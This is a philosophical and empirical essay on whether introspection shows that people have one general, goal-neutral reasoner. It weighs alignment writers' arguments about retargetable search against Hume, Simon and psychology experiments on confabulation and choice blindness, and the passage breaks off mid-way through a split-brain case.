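# Introspection as evidence that the mind contains one general, goal-neutral reasoner

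## The feeling of being one reasoner with a free choice of goals

Introspection is the forming of beliefs about one's own current or very recent mental states by attending to them. Most people come to believe through introspection that a single thinking self does all their reasoning. Suppose someone spends the morning planning a holiday, comparing flights and checking dates against the school calendar, and the afternoon looking for a broken formula in a spreadsheet. The two tasks have almost nothing in common, yet it seems to the person that the same "I" applied the same intelligence to both, and could just as well have applied it to a crossword.

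The feeling of being a single reasoner matters to an argument about machines. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) hold that humans contain a problem-solving process that works on almost any goal, and they expect that advanced AI systems may come to contain one too. The claim about humans is likely to seem obvious to anyone who has planned a holiday and fixed a spreadsheet on the same day. How strongly this impression supports the claim depends on what the claim means and which parts of it a person could observe by introspection.

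### Search and its goals

Search is finding a plan or solution by generating and evaluating candidates, or by breaking a problem into subproblems. For example, a program looking for the shortest route from Los Angeles to Seattle can't compare every possible route, because there are far too many. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) points out in *What's General-Purpose Search* that standard programs avoid listing them all. The A* algorithm works out routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and extends the most promising ones first. For each place, it adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance still to go, and it continues from the place with the lowest sum. The usual estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination, which ignores roads and obstacles. This estimate serves as a heuristic. In a mind, a heuristic is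 a learned shortcut that guides action or search and may work only for some goals or settings.

This procedure takes its start and end points as inputs, so the same steps that find a route to Seattle can find one to San Diego. Search that takes its goal as an input in this way is called retargetable. A printed sheet of directions to Seattle gets the driver there equally well, but it is useless for going anywhere else. Retargetability also lets the procedure call itself, since the leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento is another route problem with different endpoints.

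A route finder can be retargeted only within one kind of problem, so it cannot work out whom to invite to a party. General-purpose search is retargetable search that works across a very wide range of goals and situations. The example johnswentworth gives is a man called Benito, whose jobs over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these things only once.

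A "general" process here need not solve every problem, which would be computationally hopeless, and it covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan. These limits answer an objection to universal machines that the philosopher Max Black raises in *Some Remarks About Rationality*. Black argues that every mechanism is specialised. One could perhaps build a sausage machine that also made shoes, but a machine intended to do everything would do nothing. He may be right, but Benito's employer needs only a process that can handle a very wide range of problems.

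A harder question is how a process that relies on shortcuts could be general, since shortcuts are often good for only one thing. Part of johnswentworth's answer is that many heuristics depend on a person's surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. Someone short of time does well to find a gap in the calendar first, whether they plan to buy groceries, work out or watch a film. This is plausible for calendars, but whether it holds for most of the shortcuts people use is an empirical question.

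The definition of general-purpose search that johnswentworth uses also has a gap, because it covers anything that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment on the post that this seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which works for endless different datasets without weighing alternatives. The definition specifies only inputs and outputs, but search as defined above depends on what happens in between, so a record of success on many problems does not yet establish that search produced it.

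### Reason as an instrument

The idea of an intellect that will serve any goal is much older than route finders. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. On his account, reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. Neither motivates anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and knowledge of causes moves people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason cannot produce one, so Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

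Hume accepted that even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error of reasoning. He thought a desire could be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about how to get what is desired. Someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad, because reasoning has corrected the belief that the desire depended on.

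Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of artificial intelligence, restated the view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*), meaning that it can help people reach a goal but cannot choose the goal for them. In a passage quoted at the head of Spender's chapter (2024, *Simon and Knight*), Simon says that people can reason only once they have "should's", the values to achieve, and "is's", the facts of the situation. Trying to justify these by logic, he says, only leads back to other should's and is's.

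Simon chose a deliberately unpleasant test case, Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In an extract reprinted in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), he advises reading it as though preparing for a debate. He concludes that Hitler's alleged facts were false and his values outrageous, but that the reasoning was about as good as in most writing meant to persuade. He also writes that Hitler's reasoning was "hot", and that readers whose own feelings it stirred stopped checking the premises and the inferences. So a rule of inference may be the same for every goal while the people who apply it are stricter about some conclusions than about others. Instrumentalism is a thesis about what reason can establish, and it does not imply that people reason the same way whatever their goal.

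Philosophers who follow Kant reject the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that, according to Kantian constructivism, certain principles bind anyone who wills anything at all, because willing already commits a person to them. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that even the rule "take the means to your ends" binds people only if some principle also directs them to adopt certain ends. If that is right, reasoning includes examining the goal rather than simply taking it as given.

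Black makes a simpler objection to Bertrand Russell's version of instrumentalism. A traveller who buys tickets for two planes that leave at the same time for different places has chosen the right means to each end, but has plainly made a mistake. A follower of Hume can answer that a planner given both goals as a single input would find no plan that satisfied both. Korsgaard's argument is harder to answer because it concerns why anyone ought to follow the means-end rule at all.

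Still, the dispute is about what people have reason to do, and it leaves much agreement about planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) imagines a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Many philosophers deny that he ought to press it, but they can agree that his intention to press it fits his goal, and that whatever worked that out would have served a better goal equally well.

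### Four claims inside one feeling

The feeling of having turned one intelligence on the holiday and then on the spreadsheet bundles together several beliefs:

- **Unity claim:** one and the same intellect does the reasoning on every kind of problem.
- **Neutrality claim:** this intellect works in the same way whichever goal it serves.
- **Authorship claim:** the felt reasoner selects the goals and starts the reasoning.
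- **Access claim:** people can observe how their own reasoning works.

Any of these impressions could be false on its own, so evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the rest, even though they occur together.

Suppose a mind has two reasoners, one for places and timetables and one for numbers and formulas. The person chooses each goal, passes it to the reasoner that suits it, and can watch either one at work. Each reasoner treats all the goals in its own subject area alike. In this case only the unity claim is false, and the person feels like a single thinker because the choosing is all done in one place.

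A single intellect could do all of a person's reasoning and still check its work less carefully when the answer is welcome. Someone who badly wants a holiday adds up the cost, gets a total just under the limit and stops. If the total had been over the limit, they would have gone back through the figures looking for a mistake. If the holiday had been a stranger's, they would have checked once and stopped. This person chose the goal and may even notice, with some embarrassment, what they are doing. They still have only one reasoner, but it is not neutral between goals.

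Hume's own picture comes close to a mind in which only the authorship claim is false. Worry about Monday's meeting sets the goal, and the person is halfway through diagnosing the spreadsheet before deciding to work on it. A single intellect does the diagnosing and would do the same for any other worry, and the person can follow each step. The worry arguably belongs to the person as much as the intellect does, so the whole person may still be the author of the goal. But the authorship claim is about the thinking self that people seem to find when they attend to their thought.

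A mind could have one neutral intellect that serves freely chosen goals, yet show the person only its answers, just as a navigation screen shows a driver the route but not the calculation. This possibility is not far-fetched. johnswentworth lists the steps in planning a grocery trip (the shops are everywhere, so location can wait; the calendar is tight, so start there; frozen food has to go straight home) and adds that such reasoning is mostly subconscious. If so, some of the listed steps must have been reconstructed rather than observed.

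### Three kinds of evidence about the machinery

Introspective evidence consists of what people notice and report about their own thinking. It is the only direct source on how thinking seems, and it can also show what someone thought and in what order, such as considering the ferry before the flights when planning a holiday. It is much weaker evidence on whether two stretches of thought share a mechanism. Hume pointed out that some desires, such as benevolence or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and suppose that both come from one faculty "because their sensations are not evidently different". Someone who infers a single intellect because holiday planning and debugging feel alike could be making the same mistake, since several processes could share a feeling or have none. Hume's own argument that impulses come from the passions is open to the same doubt,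 because it begins from an emotion that "we feel" at the prospect of pain or pleasure.

Behavioural evidence is what people do, including which problems they solve, how long they take and where they go wrong. It can include speech, since a psychologist may record a person talking through a puzzle and treat the words as data to explain, without assuming that they are accurate. Its main weakness is that flawless behaviour reveals nothing about how the creature arrived at it. This follows from Simon's (1985) point in *Human Nature in Politics* that, to work out the objectively best action, an observer needs to know the creature's goals and its situation, and "absolutely nothing else about the organism". For example, suppose one route finder runs A* and another looks up stored answers for every pair of towns. On a fixed map, nobody could tell them apart by their routes. If a bridge closes, however,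 the first program finds a way round, while the second still sends drivers across it.

New problems and characteristic mistakes are therefore better evidence than a long record of success. Benito's list is fairly good evidence by this standard, since he can hardly have had a stored answer for housing thirteen people in two days. But he may have had stored answers to most parts of the problem, such as whom to phone and what to offer. A large stock of special skills that combine easily could also produce a list like his.

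Neural evidence shows which brain regions are active during a task and which abilities an injury removes together. If brain damage left someone unable to plan any journey but still able to debug spreadsheets, that would be strong evidence against the unity claim, unless the damage had only removed the person's knowledge of places. Activity in the same region during both tasks would support the claim only weakly, because one region could carry out different computations, just as one computer chip runs both a route finder and a spreadsheet program. A scan alone does not reveal which computation a region carries out, so researchers have to combine it with behaviour and a theory of the task.

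A study of a small artificial agent illustrates how hard this is. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find where an agent, trained by trial and reward in a toy world, stored information about its goals, and to change that information so that the agent would pursue something else. The researcher found reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be partly retargeted, and concluded that the agent had no retargetable long-range reasoning. The longer write-up, *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent*, is more careful and reports only that the researcher did not find such reasoning. Failing to find a process does not show that it is absent, even when a researcher can read and change every number inside the agent, and nobody has that kind of access to a human brain.

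## Writing out the argument and marking the steps that rest on introspection

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, a question that starts by supposing complete access to a human brain. They were discussing a proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) for AI systems that contain a retargetable search process. Researchers would find that process inside the trained system, find the system's internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, and set that concept as the goal of the search. The plan fails if the system contains no such process, and Wentworth lists its existence among his assumptions.

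Shah thought the assumption was probably false for the AI systems that matter. As a comparison, he asked whether researchers who could read an adult's brain in full detail and edit it could easily retarget that person's search. He expected that they could not. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", although he thought the result would be quite different from a human.

### From a list of jobs to a single process

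Wentworth's reason was that people already take on almost any task and work out how to do it. He listed the jobs of Benito, who had to house thirteen people at two days' notice. Benito had also set moderation policies for an online forum, written public explanations of grant decisions, made April Fools' jokes and decided which of several hundred applicants to hire on trial. Wentworth concluded that "there's clearly a retargetable search subprocess in there", and that people retarget it all the time.

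The list is behavioural evidence. A colleague could have compiled it without asking Benito what planning felt like, and Wentworth doesn't mention the feeling. The list is good evidence that a person can find workable plans for very different tasks. But Wentworth's conclusion is about something inside Benito, and reaching it takes two more steps. The first is that Benito found his plans by search, and not just by recalling and adapting what he already knew how to do. The second is that the same process did the searching each time.

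A set of separate skills could produce the same list of completed jobs, so Benito's mistakes, which the list leaves out, would be more informative. If one process did all the planning, a weakness such as forgetting to leave time for delays should show up in both the hiring and the book shipments.

Retargeting a person also differs from retargeting a process inside the person. When an employer asks Benito to ship books by Christmas, he could refuse, but he agrees because he wants to keep his job or cares about the books. His longer-term goals stay the same, and the shipment becomes a means to them. Shah raised the related difficulty that some part of the system, or of the person, must be deciding where to point the search from moment to moment. Did Wentworth want to cut that part out?

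Wentworth answered that the search calls itself, as a route finder does for each leg of a journey. The researchers would fix only the goal of the outermost search and leave it free to set subgoals. Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a learned program and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a minor part. For the same reason, he expected trouble retargeting a human.

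Wentworth had already conceded that most people "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they reuse stored responses instead of working things out afresh. He also wrote that when pressed, they are unsure what to point their search at. If so, most of what people do is not evidence of search, and the case has to rest on the occasions when a task is new to them.

The step from many tasks to one process therefore needs other support. That support could be simplicity, since one process is a simpler explanation than a dozen. Wentworth argues that part of the reason to expect retargetable search is that a planner benefits from being able to call it on each new subproblem. This is a theoretical argument that such a search would be useful, but a mind could lack it anyway. A reader may also draw on experience, since anyone who imagines doing Benito's jobs is likely to imagine the same self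 doing them all, which makes the word "clearly" sound right. Nothing Wentworth wrote in the exchange shows that he relied on this impression.

The argument also requires the search to work for almost any goal. Shah objected that the heuristics that make search fast are often specific to one goal. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate new heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the same straight-line estimate that route finders use, and it works for any two points. This shows how a goal-neutral search could get its heuristics, but not that people get theirs this way, or that such heuristics are efficient enough to compete with specialised ones.

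### Planning for somebody else's goals

In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) still proposes to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retarget the search. The most openly introspective version of the argument comes from a reader in the comments, who wrote, "I can ask myself what plans I would make" with some arbitrary different set of goals, and reported that the resulting plans were not much worse than plans for the real goals. The commenter took this to indicate that the ability to plan is, at least over short periods, essentially independent of what the planner wants.

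Part of this argument could be tested with behavioural evidence. Researchers could ask people to write plans for their own goals and for randomly assigned ones, then have strangers grade both sets. The evidence would then not depend on the planners' own impression that their plans were about equally good. But equal grades would not show that the same process produced both sets. People who imagine having a different goal also keep their real ones, which in this case might include testing a claim about minds. The exercise therefore shows how well people plan for a goal they are only pretending to have, and they might plan differently if they really had it.

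The comment was a reply to another reader, who had asked what it would take to retarget a human to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a mathematical conjecture, unsolved at the time), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life. This reader thought no small edit could do it, because a person's values are spread messily across the whole mind. The reader granted that, with perhaps a century of philosophy and neuroscience, someone might edit a person to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but thought it would be a mistake to infer from this that the mind has a slot for its ultimate goal.

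The reader imagined a clever person alone on an island for fifty years with plenty of supplies. An editor wants to keep this person working on one hard problem in number theory, but sooner or later the person will wonder why they are working on it. The editor can't just delete that question, because a mathematician needs the same open-ended questioning to choose useful special cases and related problems. If this is right, people use the same abilities to pursue a goal and to reconsider it. That would support the unity claim, but it would also make it harder to change the goal and leave the reasoning intact. The reader did not consider the matter settled, and became somewhat more optimistic about long-term retargeting after a few hours' thought.

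### A search process that receives summaries of itself

In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, includes the search process in a larger model of the mind. In this model, an agent starts with a world-model (an internal map of how things affect one another) and a collection of heuristics. Each heuristic favors an action in response to some feature of the world-model. The environment is too complex for fixed reactions, so the process that shapes the agent, such as evolution or training, adds general-purpose search.

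Ruthenis defines this search as a function that takes the current state of the world-model and a problem specification, which lists some features of the world and the values they should have. It outputs whichever available actions would bring those features closest to the desired values. In Benito's case, the specification might be that the books are abroad by Christmas. The search is retargetable by definition because the goal is one of its inputs, but the definition can't establish that people's minds contain such a search.

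Even in this model, people do not reason neutrally. The heuristics can shape the problem specification, as when pain makes someone think only about ending the pain. They can bias the search while it runs, so that a frightened person avoids considering any plan that involves the thing they fear. They can also override the result and make someone stagger back from a threat. Ruthenis thinks humans appear to show all three effects. So a person could have a perfectly neutral search component and still reason worse about a feared option than about a harmless one.

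Over time the search also works out what the heuristics are for and combines them into fewer, more abstract goals. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. His example is a vain man who grew up rich and learned to love expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection the man concludes that what he values is high status, and he would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

Ruthenis suspects that in humans this process is "done fully consciously", and he then asks what problems people run into when they reflect on their values. He does not say how he arrived at this suspicion, but it most naturally rests on introspection, since people know that they reflect consciously by noticing themselves do it. The post begins by asking how people make sense of their urges when they "look inwards", so introspection also supplies some of the facts that the model should explain.

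Near the end of the post, Ruthenis adds a suggestion that makes those facts less secure. He argues that a mind needs a separate feedback loop to know what it is thinking. The loop summarises the search's activity and returns the summary to the search as an input. A person can then look at a summary of their thoughts and redirect them, or look at a summary of that redirecting and change it too. Ruthenis suspects that this produces the feeling of free will. But each time people do this, they start another layer of search, and they never perceive the outermost layer.

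This suggestion weakens the access claim, even though both belong to the same theory. A summary, like a navigation screen, could show a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. It could also make several processes look like one if it presented them all in the same format. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that people compile their values fully consciously, because at least the outermost layer must stay hidden from them. Ruthenis may only mean that the main steps appear in the summary. If so, people can report those steps without being able to tell what carried them out.

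One reader of *Value Formation* thought it addressed real questions but doubted much of the mechanism it proposed. They saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the search, and thought more general versions of the heuristics might direct the search instead. They also traced self-awareness to a different source among the heuristics. A person reflecting on their love of silk pillows would presumably feel much the same whichever account is right.

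### Arguments from theory

Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) gives mainly theoretical support for a general reasoner. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a component that is "retargetable towards arbitrary objectives" and that needs some objective every time it runs. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a system either has or lacks. He argues that people have this property because they can model any mathematical object, if necessary with pen and paper. He also argues that any capable agent needs a similar generality, because the world is too large to fit inside its mind. The agent therefore has to use abstractions, and it can't know in advance what the next useful one will be like.

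A reader replied that even very simple systems are Turing-complete. Turing-completeness also does not make useful programs easy to find. The reader instead attributed human versatility to language and culture, which let people accumulate better concepts and methods even though they share most of their learning abilities with other animals. On this view, Benito owes much of his versatility to what others taught him. Ruthenis answered that nobody could use language or culture without a planner able to handle any new concept. That answer makes the two explanations harder to separate, because all the achievements of culture then also count as evidence for the planner.

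Ruthenis illustrates the planner with a thought experiment. Suppose you lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, relearned the rules and had an hour to think before playing against a machine that moved at random. He expects you would win easily. A psychologist could test this prediction about behaviour, at least with an unfamiliar game, and it is probably correct.

He then says you would start the hour by looking over the rules, not by playing random moves in imaginary games, and would see almost at once that the centre square is a good one to take. Ruthenis does not say that he got this from introspection, but a reader will probably check it by imagining the hour. Even if the description is accurate, it does not show where the insight comes from. Someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe still knows about lines, blocking and the value of the centre in chess, and may be drawing on that knowledge.

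### What the writers claim for introspection

In a later discussion, a reader complained that Ruthenis's view was not based on anything, because his posts cited other posts, which cited still others. The reader compared the view to a tower of wooden blocks that falls if one block moves, and said that even someone 90% sure of each block should expect a tower of more than ten to collapse. The arithmetic is right if the blocks are independent and all of them are necessary, since 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. Ruthenis replied that many features of his model did not build on one another in this way.

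He also said that the model rested on a lot of evidence about human thought and behaviour, though he had kept no list of sources. He considered citing psychological research, for example on general intelligence, to make his "arguments-from-introspection" legible to readers who saw them only as navel-gazing. So he accepted that some of his arguments were introspective, and he expected experiments to support them. Such references would help, but someone who looks for studies to illustrate a conclusion is likely to find the favourable ones, so a fair check has to include experiments that could have contradicted it.

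Introspection has a smaller role in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*, which compares the science of intelligence with physics. Soares writes that intelligence may be harder to master because it is more complicated, but perhaps somewhat easier because people have "more introspective access to a working mind" than to low-level physical fields. He is discussing how hard the science will be, and does not use this point to argue that people have a single intellect.

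Soares believes in general abilities for different reasons. Humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, which is behavioural evidence that their abilities extend far beyond the conditions that shaped them. He also argues that accurate and useful thinking has a simple logical structure, so many kinds of training lead towards it, while the goal can vary freely. This is close to a theoretical version of the neutrality claim, but it concerns what good thinking requires, and people may fall well short of that.

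Forum users have also argued about whether introspection is any guide to AI. One wrote that, from their experience with language models and introspection, it seemed fairly easy to build an entity that cares about others. Another objected that people's complex unconscious machinery can make a complicated thing like kindness feel simple, and proposed writing the thing as code or mathematics to see how long the result is. The first replied that such things seem complicated only because people do not introspect hard enough. A third, with 25 years in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, said careful introspection had given them an edge in research but denied that it reveals where motives originally come from.

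The objection about kindness applies equally to the feeling of having a single intellect. The third commenter's position is the most useful of these for the argument about humans, because the commenter allows that introspection may be both a good source of hypotheses and a poor guide to origins.

### The premises and their evidence

A premise about the brain could also support the argument. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes attributes human intelligence to "a big uniform-ish learning algorithm centered around the cortex", the brain's folded outer layer. A single learning algorithm would make a single reasoner somewhat more plausible. But one algorithm can also produce many separate skills, just as programmers can use the same training procedure to build a chess player and a translator.

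The table below sets out the whole argument. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to conclude that humans contain general-purpose search, and premise 5 extends that conclusion to AI. Premise 6 offers some support for premise 3. Premise 7 belongs to Ruthenis's fuller account, and premise 8 matters only to someone who uses introspection to support the others. None of these writers sorts premises by type of evidence. "Stated" means the writer explicitly gives that type of support, and "interpretation" means the label depends on how one reads the argument.

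| Premise | Source | Type of evidence | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People find workable plans for a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. | Wentworth, from Benito's jobs | Behavioural | Stated |
| 2. They find many of these plans by search. | Wentworth, as a conclusion from the jobs | Behavioural, with a theoretical step | Interpretation |
| 3. The same intellect does the searching on every kind of problem (unity claim). | Implied by Wentworth; Ruthenis describes a single component | Theoretical; introspective for a reader who finds it obvious from experience | Interpretation |
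| 4. It works in the same way whichever goal it serves (neutrality claim). | Wentworth on relaxation; Soares on the free parameter; the commenter who planned for other goals | Theoretical for Wentworth and Soares; introspective for the commenter | Stated for the support; interpretation that it amounts to this claim |
| 5. General-purpose search would be useful to advanced AI systems too, so they may come to contain it. | Wentworth on subproblems; Ruthenis on what any capable agent needs | Theoretical | Stated |
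| 6. One fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, underlies human intelligence. | Byrnes | Neural | Interpretation |
| 7. The search consciously reflects on a person's urges and settles their goals (close to the authorship claim). | Ruthenis, who states the conscious part as a suspicion | Introspective | Interpretation |
| 8. People can observe how their own reasoning works (access claim). | None of these writers asserts it in full; Ruthenis's account of self-awareness counts against it | Introspective | Interpretation |

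## Checking whether people know why they chose

Someone who has booked a ferry instead of a flight can usually say why, perhaps because the ferry was cheaper or the children hate airports. The answer sounds like a report of something the person observed while deciding, and if it is, it supports the access claim. But a friend who knew the family could have guessed the same reasons. To tell whether the answer is an observation or a guess, an investigator has to know what caused the choice.

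Psychologists can check whether people know why they chose by supplying a cause themselves. In *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, Wilson and Nisbett (1978) varied one part of a situation, recorded how people responded, and then asked them what effect that part had had. If people who encountered it chose differently from people who did not, it affected their choices, whatever they said afterwards. If both groups chose alike, anyone who said it had influenced them was probably wrong.

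However, the test compares groups, while the question is about individuals. If an influence changes the choice of one person in ten, the other nine are right to deny that it affected them.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known example comes from an earlier paper, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices.

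When the interviewer asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. They cited features of the stockings, such as the knit, weave or sheerness. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer were mad.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But picking situations this way biased the results less than it might seem, because the researchers were about as bad as their participants at predicting what would influence people.

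In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave the intended answer would have given it without the cue. This does not explain why people also reported influences that seem to have been absent. When a power saw outside the room disturbed people watching a film, 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect on the ratings.

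### Guessing from the outside

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason use theories they share with everyone around them to judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of the decision. If so, an outsider who has only a description of the situation should give much the same answers.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgement.

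The two sets of answers were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship). For the applicant's intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

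This is a good standard for the access claim, but the experiment is a poor way to apply it. Participants could agree with observers without guessing, just as someone who looks out of the window and someone who reads the forecast can both say that it is raining. The shared errors about the other three qualities are stronger evidence of guessing. Even there, each correlation is based on average answers about five details, which can hide a participant who particularly dislikes clumsy people and knows it.

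Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the comparison with observers confounds the test, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. Later experiments favour the critics on the main point. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could.

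### What counts as the right answer

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they defined causes in a way that made them impossible for people to report. In the stockings experiment, for example, the pairs were identical. Shoppers tend to examine a row from left to right, and if their rule is to switch whenever the next pair is at least as good as the last, they will end up with the rightmost pair. Newell and Shanks, who credit Smith and Miller with the point, conclude that position affected only the order of inspection, and that "quality" was a correct answer because the rule compares quality. They compare the shopper to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

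*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same experiment, argues that researchers testing introspection have been asking about the psychological causes of a decision process when they should ask about the process itself.

The objection rightly makes the shoppers look less foolish, but it gives less support to the claim that they had introspective access to how they chose. No shopper is on record as saying, "The last pair seemed no worse, so I took it", which someone observing the supposed process should have noticed. But the interviewer did not ask about the order of comparison, and people often leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

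A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks suggests a different explanation, that identical stockings give a shopper no reason to prefer one pair, so any reason the shopper offers will be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. Introspection might be highly reliable when people do have a reason for their choice.

This rightly limits what the experiment can prove. But people often choose between nearly equal options outside the laboratory too, such as two flights at similar prices. The shoppers also did not report lacking a reason. They seem to have felt that they had one, so that feeling cannot distinguish when people know why they chose from when they do not.

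### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can argue about the true reason for the choices in the stocking study. A card trick removes some of that doubt. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that everyone cited Nisbett and Wilson but no research programme continued their work. Johansson's team had developed its own method to fill that gap.

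In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked for the reasons. On some trials he had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He slid over the hidden card and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

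Each person judged 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Unlimited viewing time and dissimilar faces raised this to no more than 27%. Including the swaps that people claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the overall figure was at most 26%.

People fluently gave reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Some were plainly false. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Other participants praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, so part of their original reason had evidently survived. Hall and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect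 when they secretly switched samples that people had tasted or smelled. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the samples were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people mostly confabulate their explanations of real choices too. The similarity between the two sets of explanations does not establish this, since true and false explanations can sound equally confident. But it does mean that confidence and detail can't be used to tell them apart.

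Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were too polite to object. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, report that the effect persists when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social pressure. Forgetting is a more serious alternative explanation. A participant may have known why they preferred a face, forgotten within seconds, and answered by looking at the card in their hand.

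People seem less likely to forget their moral opinions so quickly. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey that used a trick to reverse some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. (In related experiments, people reject their own arguments when they believe that someone else wrote them.) Still, participants may not have held a firm view on every statement.

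Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the face experiment but had a trained interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers took this result to show that people can access their decisions through particular mental acts that they do not ordinarily perform. This makes it hard to claim that the information was never there. But the interview also made people dwell on the face they had chosen, which would help them recognise a swap even if their description of the decision was wrong.

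### The patient who explained the shovel

In some neurological patients, there is better evidence that the part of the brain that gave the explanation never had the true reason. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. A picture flashed on the left therefore goes to the right hemisphere, which can guide the left hand but usually cannot talk.

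Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed two pictures at once to a patient known as P.S. A chicken's claw appeared on the right, so it reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene appeared on the left, so it reached his right hemisphere. He then pointed to the matching pictures in a row in full view. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

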